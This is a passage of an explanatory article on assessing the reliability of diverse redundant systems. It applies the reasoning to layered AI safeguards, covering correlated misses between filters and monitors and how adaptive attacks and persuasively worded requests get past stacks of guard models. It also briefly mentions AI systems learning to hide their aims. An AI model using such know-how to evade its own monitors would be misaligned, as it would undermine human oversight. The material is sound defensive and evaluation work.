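If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001, averaged over the programs that B's team might have written. In 99 cases out of 100, B is perfect and the system never fails. In the other, the system may fail as often as A does. This difference matters over a long service life. A system with a constant pfd of 0.00001 has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 demands. For this pair the chance is at most 1 percent, because it cannot fail if B is perfect.

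### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

In practice the assessor has only beliefs about pA and pB, and those beliefs can be related even though the two draws are not. If A fails a test because its programmers misread a requirement, the assessor may reasonably wonder whether B's programmers misread it too.

Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that A's pfd is at most 0.001 and 99 percent sure that B is perfect. Multiplying 0.001 by the 1 percent doubt about B gives 0.00001, but the assessor cannot claim this figure for the system, because there is also a 1 percent doubt about A. The assessor has not said how bad A might be if that doubt is justified. In the worst case, A fails on every demand, and the system's pfd then depends on the probability that both doubts are justified.

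| How the two doubts are related | Highest system pfd |
|---|---|
| They never come true together | 0.00001 |
| They are unrelated | 0.00011 |
| They always come true together | 0.01 |

In the last row, there is a 99 percent chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1 percent chance that both A and B always fail. The average probability of failure is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a thousand times the naive product. The naive product is a safe upper limit only if the doubts about A and B never come true together, which is hard to believe when the channels share a requirement. If both take their pressure limit from the same incorrect document, A's probability of failure may be much higher than 0.001, and B cannot be perfect.

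If an assessor can rule out a pfd above 0.01 for A, the worst case falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Ordinary testing should easily rule this out, since a channel with a pfd above 0.01 will very probably fail within a thousand demands. But if the testers judge the answers by the same wrong document, they will pass the channel anyway.

### A separate allowance for common errors

Littlewood and Rushby deal with related doubts by giving them a term of their own. C is the assessor's probability that some error affects both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, and they assume that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes:

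system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of A's pfd and of the chance that B is imperfect, assuming no common error. Littlewood and Rushby consider 0.00001 plausible for C, 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for PB. With these values, the system's pfd is at most about 0.00002, and common errors account for half of that bound.

Better channels would not lower this figure much. If PA and PB were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could defend a C as low as one in 10 million, since the channels share little except their top-level safety requirements. They prefer the higher value because C also has to cover any other link between the assessor's beliefs, and they took it from the limits that British regulators place on such claims.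 Their calculation therefore shows where a regulator's limit fits in the argument, but gives no evidence for a lower one.

The formula is safe only if C covers every reason for the beliefs to be related. Littlewood and Rushby argue that hard demands are not such a reason. If A fails more often on some kinds of demand, this should not affect confidence in B, since a proof that B is correct applies to all demands equally. Zhao and colleagues, who include Littlewood, write that seeing A fail may suggest that the problem is difficult and so make B less likely to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby's argument is convincing when B has a complete, computer-checked proof. It is weaker when the case for B rests on simplicity and testing, because a difficult problem makes mistakes more likely even in a simple program.

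### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, ask the assessor for separate statements about each channel and calculate a bound that holds however the assessor's beliefs about the channels are related.

Suppose the assessor is 95 percent sure that A's pfd is below 0.00001 and 95 percent sure that the probability of B being imperfect is below 0.01. The product of those limits is one in 10 million. The system's pfd can exceed that only if at least one of the two statements is wrong, and the chance of this is at most 5 percent plus 5 percent, or 10 percent. The assessor can therefore be at least 90 percent sure that the system's pfd is below one in 10 million. Littlewood and Rushby summarize the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts."

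The rule does not limit how bad the system might be in the remaining 10 percent of cases. For the same beliefs, the limit on the average pfd (the chance that the system fails on the next demand) is 0.05, which is half a million times higher. Analysts often need this average to estimate a plant's risk.

The limit on the average falls sharply, to about five failures per million demands, if the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is below 0.001 and that B's probability of imperfection is below 0.1. Littlewood and Povyakalo print ten because of an error in one term. They also give a limit of two per million for an assessor who is sure only that the average of each quantity lies below its stated limit, but this is too low. Such an assessor could believe there is one chance in 200,000 that A always fails and B is imperfect, which alone would contribute five failures per million. The safe figure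 is ten per million, the assessor's limit on A's own average.

Another of their results supports a habit they have heard assessors describe. Assessors know they cannot simply multiply their best estimates, so they multiply deliberately pessimistic ones and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that this is safe if each figure is at least one standard deviation (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) above the assessor's average estimate. In one of their examples, the averages are about 0.0005 for A's pfd and 0.005 for B's imperfection. The system's average pfd is then at most 3.75 per million, compared with 2.26 per million if the beliefs were unrelated. The relationship between the beliefs matters little here because the assessor has fully described both, including how bad each channel might be.

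The proof does not extend to two pfds, whose product can be too low even if the assessor knows both exactly.

### What could show that a channel is perfect

The arithmetic is useful only if assessors can justify a probability of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby look for evidence in B's simplicity, formal verification (preferably with a tool that checks each step of the proof), and tests without failures. A proof doesn't guarantee perfection, because the requirements may be wrong, the tool may have a fault, or the proof may leave out the sensors. The assessor's remaining doubt should reflect how much the proof covers. Rushby had earlier suggested that probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for well-verified software.

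Any failure in these final tests, or any fault that the analysis finds, invalidates the claim. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel. This is stricter than the usual practice of repairing the fault and restarting the test, and it removes the temptation to treat a repaired program's history as evidence for the claim.

They also think following DO-178B is best understood as gathering evidence that a program is perfect, which would explain how it can support aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test this theory. They noted that software developed this way should show no faults once built and no failures in service, so there are few faults or failures to count.

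Testing is weak evidence of perfection. A long run of successes could mean that B is perfect, or that it has a fault so rare that the tests missed it. If a program fails once in a trillion demands, for example, a million successful tests do almost nothing to distinguish it from a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues examined how to assess the probability of perfection in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2015). Their later paper reports that under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with what an assessor has said, even an unlimited number of successful tests may not increase confidence in perfection.

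### Channels that are nearly perfect

In 2017, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by no longer trying to distinguish them. They call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is at most some very small number ε, chosen so that the channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system that meets two demands a year for 50 years has a 99 percent chance of avoiding failure if its pfd is 0.0001. If pB is now the probability that B is not even nearly perfect, the bound becomes:

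system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term covers the failures that a nearly perfect channel might still have, and setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's formula. The choice of ε also limits how low the claimed pfd can be. If ε is 0.0001 and A's pfd is higher than that, the formula can never give a system pfd below 0.0001, even though this ε would be small enough for one reactor's lifetime.

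Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of failure-free tests of B in an example where the assessor is 95 percent sure that A's pfd is below 100 per million. B counts as nearly perfect if it fails at most once in a million demands. They compared a development process that produces perfect programs at least 22 percent of the time with one that does so at least 90 percent of the time. The 22 percent is loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 versions never failed. The table gives the resulting limits on the system's failures per million demands, with 85 percent confidence. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows the limit from simply counting B's successful tests, at the same confidence.

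| Failure-free tests of B | 22 percent process: perfect | 22 percent process: nearly perfect | 90 percent process: perfect | 90 percent process: nearly perfect | Counting tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76 | 77 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1,900 |
| 100,000 | 76 | 74 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 19 |
| 10 million | 76 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the assessor insists on perfection, the limits stop improving after 100,000 tests. If near-perfection is allowed, they keep falling, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this benefit appears once the number of tests exceeds 1/ε, which is a million here. But by 10 million tests, counting successes gives a better limit than either method and requires no belief about how B's developers work. The argument from perfection is most useful when the evidence from development is strong and the tests are few, as in the top right of the table. If only 22 percent of the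 programs from B's process are perfect, the system's limit is not much better than the 100 per million already claimed for A.

### Objections to the argument

Littlewood and Rushby report that their audiences were sometimes surprised by the result and sometimes skeptical of it. They concede that nobody has experience assigning probabilities of imperfection, so they "really have little idea" what values assessors would give in practice. They chose a deliberately cautious value of 0.01 for B, but it is hard to judge how cautious that is without cases to compare it with. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that many authors have recommended using claims of correctness in probability calculations, but that practitioners have not done so.

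A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper objected that their simplifications may not help. Assessors who will not describe their beliefs in full, because they could be held legally responsible for a mistake, may be just as unwilling to give two or three numbers. Zhao and colleagues answered that a few numbers are much easier to defend than a complete description, and that an assessor who cannot defend even those should decline to make the claim. This is a fair answer about honesty, but assessors may still refuse to give the numbers. The mathematics guarantees only that the result is no more optimistic than the beliefs behind it, so a mistaken belief in perfection will still produce a mistaken result.

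The argument also applies only when one channel is simple. It cannot help with two complex programs, such as the command and monitor programs of an Airbus flight control computer, because nobody could plausibly claim that either is perfect. *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood, 2010) extends the approach to systems that must respond within a time limit. It also relies on one channel built for high reliability and does not measure the dependence between the channels.

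### When the simple channel acts by mistake

A second channel that can stop a reactor can also stop it needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby analyze these false actions separately from missed ones, because B might be perfect in one respect and not in the other. A program that never acts will never cause a false stop. The rate of false actions by B is at most:

rate of false actions if B is imperfect × probability that B is imperfect in this respect

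The second channel's effect on safety depends on how much harm a false action does. The system can miss a shutdown only when the plant needs one, which may be once a year, but it can trigger a false one at any moment. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the risks from both, weighting each rate by its consequences, to decide whether the second channel is worth having.

The same method applies to aircraft systems in which a complex program does the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if that program behaves dangerously. Other equipment then ignores the complex program and takes over. If the complex program behaves dangerously once in a million hours and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, missed failures occur at most once in a billion hours, the rate that aviation rules require. But if the two programs share a sensor that fails dangerously once in 10 million hours,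 the sensor alone causes dangerous failures at 100 times that rate.

Suppose that an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. If the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect in this respect, the rate of false alarms is at most one in a million hours, a thousand times the rate of missed failures. That rate is acceptable if the alarm only prompts the pilots to check something. If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby say that the chance of imperfection may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise false alarms.

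On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, which its designers had considered impossible. It was designed to treat such a reading as a sign that an electronic data link had failed, so it reset the link. The roll was real, but the monitor had done what its specification required. Littlewood and Rushby do not count this as a failure of the monitor, so a proof that it was perfect would not have helped. The specified rule was a poor guide to whether the link had failed, and such a rule may work on some occasions and not on others. Its accuracy is therefore a question of reliability, and an assessor cannot include it in the probability of perfection.

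Designers can also go too far in preventing false alarms. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. The two researchers would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and should seldom have caused a false alarm. The crew could have checked any such alarm easily, so a modest claim of perfection would have been enough. For Flight 903, where a false alarm was dangerous and the monitor could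 not reliably recognize a failed link, they concluded that a monitor was probably the wrong design.

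## What does this imply for AI safeguards built from several models?

Companies that run AI systems also use monitors on them, most of which are trained models rather than simple programs. A learned safeguard is a trained model that detects or blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions. One might screen a user's request, another might check the answer, and a third might read the numbers inside the system as it works. Developers stack safeguards hoping one will catch what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that security guides commonly recommend this, but that nobody had measured whether any two safeguards miss different requests.

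### A harmful request as a demand

Suppose a system blocks a request whenever any safeguard flags it. A harmful request gets through only if every safeguard misses it, so two safeguards form a 1-out-of-2 system. Each harmful request is a demand, and its difficulty is the proportion of safeguards, out of all that developers might have trained, that would miss it.

Suppose that 2 percent of harmful requests are hard, and that each of two filters misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 1 percent of harmful requests. If they failed independently, both would miss one harmful request in 10,000. But every request the first filter misses is hard, and the second filter misses half of those. Both therefore miss 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, of harmful requests, which is 50 in 10,000.

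| Harmful requests | One filter misses | Both miss | Product of the two miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall mix | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Only the hard ones | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The 25 percent figure is right only if the two filters' misses are unrelated within the hard group. If they missed the same half, the second filter would add nothing, and if they missed opposite halves, no harmful request would get through.

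Alotaibi and Ahmed write the dependence as a correlation. For two safeguards that each miss a proportion p of requests, with a correlation of ρ between their misses:

joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.01 and ρ is about 0.49. A correlation of only 0.1 would still give a joint miss rate of 0.11 percent, 11 times the rate under independence. When misses are rare, p² is so small that even a weak correlation adds more to the joint miss rate than p² does.

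### What different safeguards have in common

Safeguards often share training data, labels, a starting model or an idea of what counts as harm, even when they have no written specification in common. A mistake in any of these can reach every safeguard, just as a specification mistake can reach every version of a program in N-version programming.

Many developers make a safeguard by training an existing language model further on examples labeled safe or unsafe. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two Aegis-Guard models that were trained from Meta's Llama Guard, and BeaverDam, which was trained from an earlier Llama model. A system that combined Llama Guard with Aegis-Guard would have two safeguards derived from the same model.

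*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) gives an example of a shared idea of harm. The researchers ran three successive generations of Llama Guard on 669,280 requests for misinformation based on false claims. The first two typically flagged fewer than 10 percent of the requests, many of which fit none of the models' harm categories. This gap resembles a missing requirement, and another safeguard trained on the same categories would probably miss the same requests.

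*SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered controls on generative AI, includes a formula for the joint miss rate, the share of harmful requests that every layer misses. Part of that rate comes from causes that defeat all the layers at once, and adding layers cannot bring the guaranteed rate below that part. For example, if all the layers follow a policy that fails to cover one harmful request in 100, the stack will miss at least 1 percent of harmful requests. Littlewood and Rushby's allowance for errors common to both channels has the same effect.

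*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making AI systems behave safely with seven conditions that might defeat them, to see whether the methods could fail together. Three of the methods train a system on feedback from people, from another AI system or from a weaker supervisor. All three could fail under the same five conditions, such as when a system learns early in training to hide its aims, or when checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

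Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, had fewer weaknesses in common. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only condition that could defeat both was a system generalizing dangerously from its training. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It identifies where methods might fail together, but not how often.

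### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

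These figures do not show how often two models are wrong on the same question. That rate matters more for safeguards, because a filter that should block a request can only be wrong by allowing it. Two filters that are both wrong therefore give the same answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this. If two models were each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. A simple form of the measure subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement, then divides by the largest difference possible. If the two models matched on 91 percent of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The paper's version also takes into account which wrong answers the models favor and how strongly. The researchers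 grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This suggests that a model checking another's work may accept mistakes it would have made. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they say they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

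Other researchers have estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

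Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they erred independently, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten openly available models were worth about 3.5 votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

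Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. Adjusting for this explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall. The result does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which an item's difficulty is how many versions fail on it. It suggests that items can be hard for most models without being hard for people, so asking people which cases look difficult may not reveal the blind spots that a safeguard's models share.

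Fumio Machida and colleagues at the University of Tsukuba study similar combinations under the name N-version machine learning. N-version programming uses different teams and programming languages. According to 2025 slides from Machida's System Dependability Lab, machine learning developers can instead vary the learning algorithm, its settings or the input data, which costs far less than writing another program.

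Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested this on images from a driving simulator. They counted missed objects and false detections as errors, and measured the proportion of all objects and detections that every model in a group got wrong. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19 percent. Adding a second YOLO model reduced the shared errors to about 15 percent. Adding RT-DETR, which has a different architecture, reduced them to 10 percent, and using five models of different kinds reduced them to 4 percent.

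The pair of models that shared the fewest errors included SSD, the least accurate of the five models with published individual scores. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument that a weaker method can be a useful partner if it fails on different demands. But a system that combines models still has to identify which detections are correct. The best combination of four models scored 0.61 on a standard accuracy measure, only slightly above the best single model's 0.59, and adding a fifth model lowered the score.

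### When somebody chooses the requests

Unlike reactor emergencies, people who want harmful answers look for weaknesses in the protection system. In the example with two filters, the 0.5 percent joint miss rate applies to the overall mix of harmful requests. Someone who has learned what the hard requests look like can send only those, and gets past both filters a quarter of the time. If that person sends ten different hard requests, the chance that at least one gets through is about 94 percent, compared with about 5 percent for ten requests from the overall mix.

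Alotaibi and Ahmed say that the analogy with redundant equipment stops here, because an attacker can see what the safeguards share and choose requests accordingly. An average over a fixed demand profile is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. Littlewood and Miller's reasoning about a single demand still applies, so the chance that both filters miss request x is θA(x) × θB(x), but an attacker looks for the request where this product is largest. This makes it even more valuable for the filters to have different weak spots, because a request that fools one will usually fail against the other.

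Safeguards also change more often than flight control programs. Developers retrain them when new attacks appear and replace the AI systems that the safeguards protect. After each change, earlier test results may no longer apply. Training every safeguard on the same newly discovered attacks may also make the safeguards more alike, as a shared test suite does to programs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends checking, before each update, whether the assumptions behind the existing safeguards still hold.

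The correct answer can also be unclear. Knight and Leveson had a reference program to check against, but whether a request is harmful is often a matter of judgment. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined a safeguard's errors by hand and attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Wrong labels can make joint misses seem more or less common than they are. Two safeguards that correctly pass a harmless request will appear to fail together if the request is labeled harmful. If the labels and the safeguards come from the same flawed guidelines, requests that both safeguards wrongly pass will count as successes.

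### What happened when researchers attacked a stack of safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with relatively weak safety training, by trying to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests. They used two kinds of automated attack that adapted to each safeguard. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with no safeguard and with each of four safeguards.

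| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 |
| Guard model that classifies requests and answers | 3 | 19 |
| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 75 | 7 |
| Vote over several altered copies of the request | 65 | 19 |
| Filter for improbable text | 72 | 24 |

The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidate requests, which probably explains most of its lower success rates. The smaller number of requests cannot explain why it did better against the guard model, which was by far the best safeguard against the first attack but barely helped against the second.

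Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three meanings of "fail together." First, an attacker may get the same harmful answer past two safeguards by wording the request differently for each. Second, a single wording may get past both. Third, an attacker may defeat the whole system, in which one layer can change what the next receives. The rate of each kind of failure can't be calculated from the rates of the other two.

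For the first meaning, the researchers compared pairs of safeguards under the first attack. Without the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so the researchers could not show that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the attack itself produced. Some harmful answers were easier to obtain than others, and adjusting for this removed 71 percent of the average correlation, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. The same adjustment removed only 34 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

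They then attacked a stack of six safeguards that did not include the guard model, and 57.3 percent of attempts succeeded. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted about 14 percent. The model refuses some requests without any safeguard, which already lowers each of the six rates, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times. The strongest safeguard alone let through 64.7 percent, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven points.

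A more careful prediction, based only on the harmful requests that had succeeded against each safeguard separately, was 47 percent, still ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance is another likely cause, because an attack does not succeed on exactly the same requests each time. With a correlation of 0.62, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on about 67 percent of requests, although each succeeds on 74 percent, so this method would make two safeguards that do nothing appear to help.

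The results for harmless requests were easier to interpret because nobody was trying to get around the safeguards. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 requests were refused with at least one of them, but the combined stack refused 83. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or the text it receives, and together they caused refusals that none caused alone.

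Both models are small and old, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the results apply to the most capable systems. They chose a weakly protected model because nobody can measure how often two safeguards fail together if the safeguards hardly ever fail. Butler and Finelli had the same problem with highly reliable software.

### Testing, choosing and combining safeguards

Developers can still apply the main lesson of the software experiments by measuring joint misses directly. In the example with two filters, 1,000 requests from the overall mix would produce about five joint misses, compared with 0.1 if the filters failed independently, so even a modest test would probably reveal the overlap. The test should include the unprotected model for comparison. Two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards were perfectly correlated on 800 shared requests because neither blocked any of them. General diversity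 scores are less useful. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that several of them partly reflect the models' accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, combinations whose members shared more errors gained less from voting.

Developers who choose safeguards by where they fail need to compare the requests each one misses, not just error rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested several models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B missed 8 percent of harmful content but raised false alarms on 85 percent of harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent and raised false alarms on 10 percent. The two models would not necessarily make a good pair, even though they make opposite kinds of error. Blocking whatever either model flagged would stop at least 85 percent of harmless content, and blocking only what both flagged would miss at least 54 percent of harmful content.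 One model may simply be stricter than the other, so developers should set safeguards to similar false alarm rates before comparing what they miss.

The functional diversity of reactor channels suggests giving AI safeguards different kinds of information too. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that layers rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted part cannot defeat them all. For example, a classifier might read the text of a request while a monitor examines the AI system's internal state. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested such a monitor on three models. It flagged 45, 218 and 143 harmful requests that the models had apparently answered, so it added information. But the models also answered 366, 411 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests that both the monitor and a separate text classifier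 missed. Both safeguards were judging the same wording, and the monitor relied on the internal state of the model that had been persuaded. A check on the system's later actions, such as which files an AI agent tries to open, would depend less on the wording.

Pairing a learned safeguard with a fixed rule increases diversity further. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes combining neural networks with decision trees and rule-based systems. For an AI agent that makes payments, a trained model could look for signs of fraud while ordinary code blocks any payment above a set limit, a check that persuasive wording cannot change. If there is a 1 percent chance that the rule contains a fault, there is at most a 1 percent chance that an attacker can get a payment above the limit through, even if the attacker can always fool the trained model.

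This works only for harms that a rule can describe. A payment limit is easy to define, but no short rule can decide whether a chemistry question is dangerous. For such questions, developers have to rely on learned safeguards and limit what the AI system can do. *SAGE* proposes a structure in which the classifier has no route to restricted functions, so its mistakes cannot grant access to them.

### Why imperfect diversity can still be worth having

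In the example with two filters, the second filter halves the number of harmful requests that get through, which is still far short of the hundredfold improvement that independence would give. It also halves the success rate of somebody who sends only hard requests. In general, a second safeguard reduces the miss rate by the first one's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the second catches what the first missed. Even when their failures are strongly correlated, adding the second safeguard helps unless it misses everything that the first does.

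That gain can be too small to justify adding a model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Adding safeguards also blocks more harmless requests, so counting how often at least one model is right is misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, while a majority vote scored 84.3 percent and the best single model 90.5 percent. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right almost 99 percent of the time. Similarly, a large enough set of filters can catch nearly every harmful request while also blocking most harmless ones.

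The best argument for keeping several kinds of safeguard is that nobody knows which attack will come next. The added instruction to refuse did nothing against Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack, but it was the most effective safeguard against the second, cutting successes from 22 to 7 percent. The guard model helped against the first attack but not the second. A developer who tried only the first attack would probably have dropped the instruction, especially since it raised refusals of harmless requests from 8 to 39 percent. One who tried only the second might have dropped the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test the two safeguards together, so nobody knows how well the combination would work.
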